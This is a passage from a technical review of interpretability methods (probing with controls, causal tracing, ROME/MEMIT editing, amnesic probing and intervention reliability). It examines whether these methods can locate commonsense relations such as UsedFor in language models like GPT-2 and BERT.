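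Several recent papers measure such clues directly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 points. *Excess Separability* (2026) combines a random-label control with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between two sets of items. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one probe beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline could use features of the prompt. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests a probe for mistakes on a type of error left out of its training.

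### Predicting the hidden state from its features

Another way to separate correlated features is to reverse the direction of the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe. They use linear regression to predict the hidden state from known features of the input, such as the word and its grammatical role. Then they remove one set of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes:

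contribution of a feature = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all features.

A feature that only duplicates the others adds nothing to the prediction, even if an ordinary probe can decode it easily. In BERT-base, removing either the grammatical or the word features made the prediction worse, and removing the word features had the larger effect. Grammatical information in BERT is therefore not just a by-product of word identity, at least as far as the experiment's fixed word vectors capture word identity.

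Predicting features from hidden states can give very different results from predicting hidden states from features. In a speech model trained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could identify speech sounds from the top layers. But sound features contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' hidden states, which mostly reflected the speaker. An ordinary probe can therefore find information that makes up only a tiny part of the hidden state.

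For UsedFor, a researcher could predict the hidden state at "cutting" from the head, the tail, the template and the relation. If leaving out the relation makes the prediction worse, the state contains something that the separate words and the template don't explain. Shen and colleagues warn that the measured contributions depend on which features the researcher includes and how detailed they are, and that the method doesn't establish causation. It also can't separate features that always occur together, such as relation and template when AtLocation pairs use templates that no other relation uses.

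### Checks for a commonsense probe

- Keep the heads and tails of the test pairs out of training. If words must recur, add a control task with one random label per word.
- Take all relations from the same source and put every pair into the same templates.
- Include mismatched pairs made from the same words, such as (knife, sleeping), and associated pairs without the relation, such as (knife, fork).
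- Train the same kind of probe on the head alone, the tail alone, fixed word vectors and an untrained copy of the model.
- Shuffle labels within types of tail, to find out how much the type alone predicts.
- Test on a template or subject area that was absent from training.
- Plot the real and control scores separately for every layer, with error bars.

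## Causal tracing and editing of commonsense judgements

Causal tracing tests whether the model uses the UsedFor relation at layer 9, which a probe doesn't show even if it passes all these checks. The method changes the hidden states, one token and layer at a time, and measures the effect on the answer.

### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the method to find out where GPT-style models recall facts. It takes a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and runs the model three times:

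1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the input is noisy again, but the researcher replaces one hidden state, at token i after layer l, with the state saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything that follows.

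If P is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run and P*(i, l) its probability in the restored run, then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h_i^(l) = P*(i, l) − P*.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), P is 0.923 and P* is 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring the last token of "Needle" after a middle layer raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the total. If restoring "city" at the same layer gave 0.003, its indirect effect would be 0.002.

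Because the hidden state is a running sum, a peak after layer 15 doesn't isolate what layer 15 added. Researchers therefore also restore the MLP or attention updates alone. Restoring a single update usually has little effect, so they restore the updates from several neighbouring layers together. With the five-layer window that Hase and colleagues use, the value for layer 12 measures the effect of restoring layers 10 to 14. Another variant restores a hidden state but holds the later MLP updates at that token to their corrupted values. If the indirect effect shrinks, it depended on those MLP blocks.

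*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect more generally, as the change in an output measure when a researcher sets an internal state to a different value. Instead of adding noise, the researcher can set the state to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to a state from another prompt. The choice can affect which layers show the largest effects.

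Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The average indirect effect was 8.7 points at layer 15, at the last token of the subject. MLP updates at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so the team proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

### Judging whether an event is plausible

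Gupta and colleagues tested whether commonsense judgements also depend on particular layers. They used two sets of short statements, PEP3k (3,062 physical events) and 20Q (5,096 statements from games of Twenty Questions). They had GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL classify statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Tree kicks ball" (false). Since plausibility depends on the whole statement, they corrupted the subject, verb and object in separate experiments.

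Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL got 51.3% of the PEP3k validation statements right, which is about chance, and its traces showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on 1,225 other statements, it got 77.1% right, and two areas stood out in its traces. One was the last token in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model forms its answer there. The other was the last token of the corrupted word in the early layers. Holding the MLP updates at their corrupted values clearly reduced this early effect. Results on 20Q were similar, with accuracy rising from 51.9% to 74.0%.

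Causal tracing can only find information that affects the output being measured, so the lack of a pattern before fine-tuning doesn't show that GPT-2 XL had no localised knowledge of soil or trees. If the model's answer hardly depends on the statement, adding noise to the subject hardly changes the answer, and restoring a clean hidden state has almost no effect either.

Gupta and colleagues contrast the early layers they found for commonsense judgements with the middle layers found for facts. Part of this difference may come from the length of the subjects. If "soil" is a single token, restoring its hidden state after layer 1 recovers nearly everything the noise removed, because only one layer has processed the noisy version, so a large early effect is almost guaranteed, whatever the task. With "The Space Needle", restoring only the last token after layer 1 leaves the rest of the name noisy.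 The MLP results are harder to explain this way, but the model may simply need early MLP blocks to recognise any word.

### Common sense or a new classifier?

The clear traces come from a model that had just been fine-tuned to classify statements, so they may reflect the new classifier as much as the model's common sense. Fine-tuning on 1,225 statements probably didn't teach GPT-2 XL what soil absorbs or what trees can't do. Much of the knowledge behind the 26-point gain probably came from pretraining, and fine-tuning taught the model to express it as True or False. But the model could also have learned shortcuts, such as labelling most statements with "tree" as the subject False.

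Fine-tuning may have taught the model a new way to get from the words to the answer, even if the model already had the knowledge. One could test this by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-2 XL to judge something else about the same statements, such as whether the subject is alive. If causal tracing highlighted the same early MLP layers, they would be important for reading words in general, and their role in plausibility judgements would not be evidence that they hold common sense in particular.

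Gupta and colleagues also traced models after correcting their mistakes. The largest indirect effect at the verb was 0.468 in a model corrected by editing the weights there, compared with 0.200 in one corrected by further fine-tuning. They take this as support for the link between tracing and editing. However, the edit worked by making the MLP blocks at the verb produce the right answer, so the answer would depend more on the verb afterwards, wherever the model had held the relevant knowledge before.

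### Traced layers and edited layers

The edits treat part of an MLP block as a memory. Its second weight matrix W turns a vector k, which represents the word at the chosen token, into an output v. To change an answer, the researcher first finds an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, and then adjusts W so that k produces v*. In ROME, the single-layer method of Meng and colleagues, the new matrix is

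W_new = W + Λ(C^(−1)k)^T, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C^(−1)k)^T k)

where C summarises the vectors k from a sample of Wikipedia text and helps limit the effect on other inputs. Multiplying by k confirms that the edit works:

W_new k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*.

Gupta and colleagues adapted MEMIT, a later version that spreads the change over several layers. They tried different tokens and layers on the validation statements, then applied the best settings to the mistakes in a separate test set. The table gives their results for PEP3k.

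| Model | Edited word | Layer with the largest traced effect | Best layers to edit | F1 on the test set after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Subject | 8 | 4–8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | Verb | 4 | 4–8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Object | 12 | 1–5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Subject | 5 | 1–5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Verb | 5 | 6–8 | 91.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Object | 12 | 3–5 | 86.7 |

Both models scored about 76% before editing. In three of the six rows, the best layers to edit don't include the layer with the largest traced effect. The gap is widest for the object, where the effect peaks at layer 12 in both models but the best edits are in the first five layers. Gupta and colleagues tried those early layers because the object also had a smaller peak near the start. But they mostly searched near the peaks, so their results don't show whether edits at, say, layer 20 would have worked as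 well.

The F1 scores also overstate how far the edits changed the model's knowledge, because each edit used the right answer to the statement it was correcting. A harder test used 265 PEP3k statements that both models had misjudged, and variations on them. Editing the verb in GPT-2 XL corrected 87.9% of the original statements. But the model's accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%, and its score on the reasoning steps behind the statements stayed at 31.1%. The edit also changed the model's answers to more than 40% of the related statements whose answers should have stayed the same. It therefore seems to have attached a new answer to certain words without changing much of what the model knew about the event.

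Some of the paraphrases are poor tests. For example, the 20Q version counts "Furniture can be noisy" as false, although a chair can creak. Later work has tried to make commonsense edits generalise better. *ConKE* (2024) adds abstract versions of the knowledge to each edit, and *CaseEdit* (2025) builds editing tasks for small models from the 2020 version of ATOMIC.

### Tracing whole phrases from ATOMIC

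*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* adapts causal tracing to answers longer than one word, using 100 examples for each of ATOMIC's 23 relations. One prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", with the recorded answer "live happily ever after". The researchers add noise to the text before the relation, restore hidden states, and treat the three highest-scoring layers as where the knowledge is stored. The MLP layers they identified were mostly in the early and middle parts of the model, while the attention layers were scattered throughout. They conclude that commonsense knowledge is more dispersed than factual knowledge.

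The scoring makes this conclusion hard to assess. After each restoration, the model writes an answer, GPT-4 and Llama-3 8B rate its similarity to the recorded one, and the average rating is the layer's score. The researchers do not subtract the corrupted run's rating. Suppose the corrupted model already writes "be happy" and gets 0.60, and restoring layers 5 and 25 gives 0.62 and 0.61. The indirect effects would be only 0.02 and 0.01, but by the paper's measure both layers seem to hold a lot of knowledge. Picking the top three layers doesn't solve this, because some layers will always rank highest, even if the differences are noise. Scattered results could therefore mean that the knowledge is dispersed or that restoration had little effect.

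Summing the log-probabilities of the recorded answer's tokens would remove the need for model judges and detect changes too small to alter the model's output. Many sensible answers would still count as wrong, but tracing facts with equally long answers in the same way would show how much of the dispersal comes from answer length.

The paper's second experiment compares the vector entering each attention or MLP block with the vector leaving it, using their cosine similarity and the overlap between their 50 highest-ranked words. For facts, the similarity was near zero at most MLP layers but clearly higher in the middle ones. For commonsense knowledge, it was near zero only in the early and middle MLP layers. At most attention layers, it was near zero for both types of knowledge.

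The paper interprets a similarity near zero as a large contribution from the layer when describing the method, but as a small contribution when analysing the results.

| Meaning of similarity near zero | MLP layers that matter for facts | MLP layers that matter for common sense | Attention layers that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contribution | All except the middle | Early and middle | Most |
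| Small contribution | Middle | All except the early and middle | Few |

The paper's conclusion about commonsense knowledge holds only if near-zero similarity means a large contribution. But that would put facts outside the middle layers, which contradicts both Meng and colleagues and the paper's own description of facts, so no single reading of the measure supports both conclusions. The measure is also a poor guide to where a model stores anything, because a layer can change a vector for reasons unrelated to the question.

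The editing results suggest a smaller role for attention than the paper's conclusion does. In GPT-J, edits succeeded 60.3% of the time when the method changed both MLP and attention weights, 58.5% with MLP weights alone, and 18.8% with attention weights alone, compared with 14.5% for the unedited model. Attention layers may still hold substantial commonsense knowledge and just be harder to edit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) suggests this may be because attention's output at one token mixes information from other tokens, which makes it difficult to confine an edit to one association.

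### Why tracing is a poor guide to editing

Hase and colleagues tested directly whether tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success as

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

and compared it with the share of the total effect that restoring the MLP updates around that layer recovered. If editing worked best where the model held the fact, the two should rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

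| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7 |
| Traced effect at that layer | 1.6 |
| Both | 94.8 |

Tracing therefore added 0.1 points to what the choice of layer already explained. This comparison is of limited use because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The layer probably predicts the score so well mainly because edits at the last layer often fail.

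But the result held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The link was clearest, at about 3 points, when they edited the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject, which is very close to what causal tracing itself measures.

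Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact during processing, while editing shows where a change can override it. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Since information builds up over many layers, a strong edit at one layer may outweigh what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

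Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, find that the best possible edits at random locations can produce a desired behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. The same caution applies to the hidden-state edits that Hernandez and colleagues made with linear maps.

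An edited answer may also emerge at a different layer from the original. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL's answer to where Elon Musk was born. "South", the start of the correct answer, reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. This is only one example, but it shows that an edit can change an answer without reproducing how the model reached the original one.

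Hase and colleagues studied only facts, and they note that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. The mismatch at the object suggests a similar problem for plausibility judgements, but a proper test would require editing every layer, including those with small traced effects.

### Rewording a fact can move the peak

Benz and colleagues also traced several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

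| Prompt | Expected answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

They chose these prompts by hand and caution that firm conclusions would need a larger study. The traced layers usually fell in a similar region of the model, so tracing may still identify a broad range of layers. But a researcher who used only one wording could easily mistake an effect of that wording for a property of the fact.

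The form of the knowledge can affect where tracing locates it even more. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rules in GPT-J had their largest traced effects at layers 2 to 4 when the prompt gave a formula or a description, and at layers 13 to 15 when it gave a worked example. Applying a rule requires extra computation, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the model stores the rule twice.

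Commonsense relations are especially prone to this problem because they have no standard wording. UsedFor(knife, cutting) could become "A knife is used for", "People use a knife for" or a true-or-false question. Gupta and colleagues' results give layer 5 for the subject and layer 12 for the object, but this seven-layer difference is smaller than the eight-layer spread for the Eiffel Tower in the same model. Their figures are averages over many statements and should be more stable than single traces, but they come from only one sentence pattern. Tracing each relation in several wordings would show how much of the difference remains.

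### Relation neurons and masked models

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP units, rather than whole layers, that respond to a relation whatever its subject. For each of 12 factual relations in Llama-2, they ranked the units by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then switched off the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the MLP units in the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of these were in the middle layers.

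Switching off the units lowered accuracy for most relations, even on facts whose subjects had not appeared in the prompts used to find the units. Switching off 3,000 random units made little difference. Combining a simple probe with an intervention gives better evidence than either alone. However, each relation kept its own prompt wording, so some units may respond to words such as "CEO" more than to the relation itself.

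The units weren't each specific to one relation either. The relations for a person's mother and a person's father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, and switching off one relation's units sometimes improved answers about another. Liu and colleagues took their facts from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues used for linear maps, and kept only relations with more than 300 facts. None of the dataset's eight commonsense relations has more than 76, so the experiment doesn't show whether UsedFor or AtLocation has units of this kind.

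Most causal tracing uses GPT-style models. The closest recent evidence for models trained like BERT comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026). Like BERT, masked diffusion models learn to fill in masked words, but they also generate whole answers by filling in masks over several steps. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with GPT-style models of similar size.

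In all four models, restoring the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. The masked models might not have shown this effect, because in them the subject's other tokens can also attend to the complete name. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the masked models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model predicted correctly with similar confidence. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly. The facts were again encyclopedic, and neither LLaDA nor Dream is a version of BERT, so the result doesn't locate BERT's commonsense knowledge.

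### Newer interventions on common sense

Two recent papers describe interventions on commonsense judgements that don't require fine-tuning the model as a classifier. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses directions in the hidden states that distinguish probable events from improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. Adding one of these directions at every token during generation made the text more surprising. The effect was smallest for the improbable direction, larger for the impossible one and largest for the inconceivable one. This suggests that the models' representations of plausibility can influence the text they generate. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, and the edited models sometimes produced fragments of run-on sentences, which could also make the text more surprising.

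*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests language models on questions about cause and effect, some of which contradict common sense. Probes could read the correct causal direction from the models' hidden states with at least 94% accuracy, even though the models often gave the wrong yes-or-no answer. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 27 with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This raised accuracy by 26.1 percentage points more than inserting a random vector of the same size did.

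The hidden state therefore affects the answer, but layer 27 is at or next to the end of this 28-layer model. By then, the state may contain little more than the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give, so the replacement could have transferred an answer without any knowledge of causes. Repeating the test at earlier layers, with a mix of source questions answered "yes" and "no", would help show whether the replacement transfers knowledge of causes or only an answer.

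## Why probes and interventions locate knowledge in different layers

The layer where a probe reads a relation best (probe-based localisation) can differ from the layer where an intervention has the largest effect (causal localisation), even when both methods work perfectly. A probe measures whether a label can be read from a hidden state, while an intervention measures whether changing that state changes the answer. Two three-layer toy networks show that the results can differ in either direction.

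### A readable state with no effect

Suppose a network completes sentences such as "A knife is used for". Let z be +1 if people use the object for cutting and −1 if they don't, with equal numbers of each. Layer 1 writes z at the object's name, layer 2 copies it to the last token, and layer 3 changes nothing. If s is the value at the object's name and t the value at the last token, then

s^(1) = s^(2) = s^(3) = z

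t^(1) = 0, and t^(2) = t^(3) = s^(1).

The network outputs "cutting" if t^(3) is positive. The original value stays at the object's name. The table shows the results of probing each state for z, or of replacing it with the state from an object of the opposite kind.

| Hidden state | Probe accuracy (%) | Answers changed by replacing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name, after layer 1 | 100 | 100 |
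| Object's name, after layer 2 or 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Last token, after layer 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Last token, after layer 2 or 3 | 100 | 100 |

A probe on the hidden state at the object's name succeeds after every layer. But replacing that state after layer 2 has no effect, because the last token already has its own copy of the information. Hernandez and colleagues' edits at late layers failed in the same way.

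### An influential state that a linear probe can't read

The second network judges whether people use an object for an activity. It uses the earlier example, with a = ±1 for "knife" or "bed" and b = ±1 for "cutting" or "sleeping", where the right answer is "yes" when a × b = 1. Apart from the choice of symbols, this is the exclusive-or of two bits. The last token's hidden state is

h^(1) = h^(2) = (a, b, 0)

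h^(3) = (a, b, a × b)

and the network answers from the third number.

Before layer 3, a linear probe can again do no better than chance. Yet reversing the sign of *a* after layer 1 flips every answer, because layer 3 then computes −*a* × *b*.

At layer 1, the intervention changes information that the answer depends on, but the network does not compute the relation until two layers later. Replacing "knife" with "bed" in the input would also flip the answer, even though the input does not store what knives are for. A large causal effect can therefore appear before the relevant computation, just as high probe accuracy can persist after the model has finished using the information.

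### Counting objects in images

Both kinds of mismatch appear in an experiment on images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten shapes. The model divides an image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and produces its answer from an extra summary token.

One experiment used an image of two objects and a copy with one of them deleted. In the middle layers, replacing the remaining object's hidden state in the one-object image with its hidden state from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The object was in the same place in both images, so its hidden state must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

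| Token | Where a linear probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy | Where replacing the state changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object present in both images | Final layers | Middle layers |
| Summary token | From the middle layers | Final layers |

The mismatch at the object may be smaller than it looks, because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the intervention only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A hidden state that encoded only "several objects" could move the answer to 2 even if a probe did badly at reading the exact count from it. This would fit what happened when Huang and Chang copied hidden states from a four-object image into a one-object image: one object's state raised the answer to 2, and even three objects' states together never raised it to 4. The probe also had only 750 training images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each hidden state. Training a probe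 on more images to separate one object from two would make the comparison fairer.

The summary token's result is harder to attribute to the probe. Its state in the middle layers already contained enough information to count accurately, yet replacing it there didn't change the model's answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still adding information from the object tokens, which the intervention hadn't changed. They call this explanation preliminary. They confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

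### Information the training task did not need

A model can also encode information that it doesn't need for its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary examples. They then tested how well a probe could identify the tense of new sentences, where guessing would score 50%.

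For a model that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training. For a recurrent network, an older type of language model, it scored 82.8% and 82.9%. Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the first model started from random vectors instead, the probe scored 61.4% and 61.3%.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the model compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which did not help with the task. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the model had smaller hidden states.

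These were small models from before the transformer. The experiment would be hard to repeat with a commonsense relation in GPT-2, because almost any fact about knives helps to predict some text, so one can't easily say that the fact was never useful for prediction. But a model may still encode a fact that it doesn't use in a particular sentence. In "The knife fell on the floor", the hidden state at "knife" may encode cutting without this affecting the prediction of the next word.

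### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT-base uses the properties that probes detect. Their method removes a property from the hidden states and measures how much worse the model then predicts words. The removal algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
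2. Remove the directions the probe relies on. For a probe with one weight vector w, this replaces each hidden state h with h − (w·h / w·w)w, which makes the probe's score w·h zero for every word.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states and repeat, until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.

BERT then continues from the changed states. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT normally scores about 94% on this task.

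| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
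| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance. This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was close to zero (p = 0.87), but this broader claim is less secure because a test with six properties could have detected only a very strong correlation. The raw losses also depend on how many directions the method removed from the hidden state, which was 738 of 768 for dependencies. Measuring importance by the extra loss compared with random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about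 0.58.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. For dependencies, it needed 41 projections, compared with 779 for INLP.

| Property | Words right after INLP (%) | After equal random removal (%) | Words right after mean projection (%) | After equal random removal (%) |
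|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those losses aren't evidence that BERT used those properties. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more damage. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a label, gave the same pattern with smaller losses. BERT seems to use grammatical information to predict words, but much of the original loss came from general damage.

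### The layers where removal matters

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at each layer in turn. When a mask token replaced the word, removing coarse part of speech hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probe accuracy was above 80% at every layer, but removal hurt most at layer 11, where it lowered prediction accuracy by 41 percentage points more than random removal did. A researcher could not have predicted either pattern from probe accuracy alone.

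The peak at layer 3 resembles the exclusive-or network, in which early states matter before a linear probe can read the label. But INLP can remove only what its probes detect, and they detected the property less well at layer 3. The damage there may come partly from removing related information, such as the identity of nearby words. Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers may rely on any feature that correlates with the label. However, coarse part of speech passed the random-removal control in both studies, so its layer results are more credible than those for dependencies.

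### Answers that the output doesn't express

*Causal Tongue-Tie* compares probes with models' own answers on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The logit lens scored 50.0% to 58.3%, so the probe was using information that the output layer could not yet turn into an answer.

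It's less clear whether the models used this information. The researchers found the main direction in which hidden states differed between paired questions with opposite answers. Changing a state's value along this direction altered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the difference between its outputs for paired questions by 96.3%, which the researchers take as evidence that the model uses it.

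This second result is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose the direction in which the pairs differed most. Removing that direction would make the outputs more alike whatever it represented. Removing all linear information about the answer with LEACE reduced the difference by only 21.6%, so most of the difference may come from something else, such as the order of cause and effect in the question.

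The paper acknowledges that its label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and that a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% on others. The answer format also mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer supported by the premises 26.3% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question but 98.8% of the time when choosing between two causal directions. A hidden state that seems to have no effect in one format may therefore affect the answer in another.

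Even if a probe's direction influences the output, the features with the largest weights in the probe may contribute little to that influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to divide one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. Removing features that a truth probe relied on and that also ranked high in estimated effect on the output changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

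Choosing features by their estimated effect naturally favoured the first group. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. A change in that score is therefore a poor indicator of a change in behaviour, and it is all that Diera and Scherp measured.

### Incomplete or damaging interventions

An intervention can fail by leaving some of the target information in place or by damaging other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* For sentences such as "The boy with the keys ____ the door", they changed or removed the information in BERT's representations that the subject is singular. They used separately trained probes to check whether the intervention had worked and whether the number of the other noun, "keys", was still readable.

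Completeness is 1 if the intervention fully achieves its aim and 0 if it fails entirely. For a change from singular to plural, it equals 1 minus the distance between the probe's actual prediction and a confident prediction of "plural". The second score measures how well the other noun's information survives. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of control tasks, so the table calls it preservation. Reliability combines the two scores:

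reliability = 2 × completeness × preservation / (completeness + preservation).

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number with linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Switches number with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number with a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

These scores are for the last layer, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods based on non-linear probes did best at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best at layers 10 to 12. A researcher who used AlterRep at every layer might find larger effects in the late layers partly because the method works better there. The shape of a causal layer profile can therefore depend partly on the intervention method, just as the shape of a probe profile depends partly on the probe.

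A stronger intervention doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful methods may change the target more completely but also cause more collateral damage. It is then hard to tell whether the intended change or the damage affected the model's behaviour.

### Hidden states that no sentence produces

INLP's low completeness may also be due to an unreliable checking probe. After a perfect removal, the probe should assign equal probability to singular and plural. But no English sentence contains a "boy" with no grammatical number, so the probe was never trained on such a representation. Canby and colleagues suspect that this problem affects all removal methods.

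The same difficulty applies to the model's later layers. If a researcher removes everything about cutting from the hidden state at "knife", the result may not resemble the state for any object, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to what a knife is for. Replacing the state with one from a sentence about a spoon avoids some of this problem, because the model produced that state itself. But pairing it with the rest of a sentence about a knife can still create a combination that never occurs in normal processing.

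### Back-up copies

Interventions can also miss information that the model uses if the model has more than one copy of it. Suppose the output depends on the sign of u + v, where u and v come from two components and both equal z. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the sign, so testing the components separately shows no effect, even though the model loses the answer when both are set to zero.

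Barez and colleagues note that transformers can represent and process the same information in many components. Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT can recover information after it is removed. They left the word visible, removed its coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points. Later layers may have rebuilt the property from other tokens or from non-linear traces that INLP missed. Removing several copies at once can reveal whether a model depends on information it holds in more than one place, but it also increases the risk of damaging the model more generally.

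### Evidence for a site of UsedFor

To call layer 9 the site of UsedFor is to say that layer 9 computes the relation and that the model's answers depend on the result. A peak in probe accuracy establishes neither, and Hase and colleagues' results show that a successful edit at that layer wouldn't either. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a component is necessary, whether it is sufficient, whether swapping it between inputs changes the output accordingly, and whether the effects are specific and stable. For UsedFor, convincing evidence would include the following results:

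- A probe that passes the control tests fails on the hidden states entering layer 9 and succeeds on those leaving it, for words absent from its training data.
- Removing layer 9's own update lowers accuracy on UsedFor questions much more than removing an equally large random part of the hidden state. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the necessity score is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75.
- Replacing the relevant part of that update with its counterpart from "A bed is used for" makes the model complete "A knife is used for" with "sleeping".
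- The same replacement leaves the completion of "A knife is found in" unchanged.
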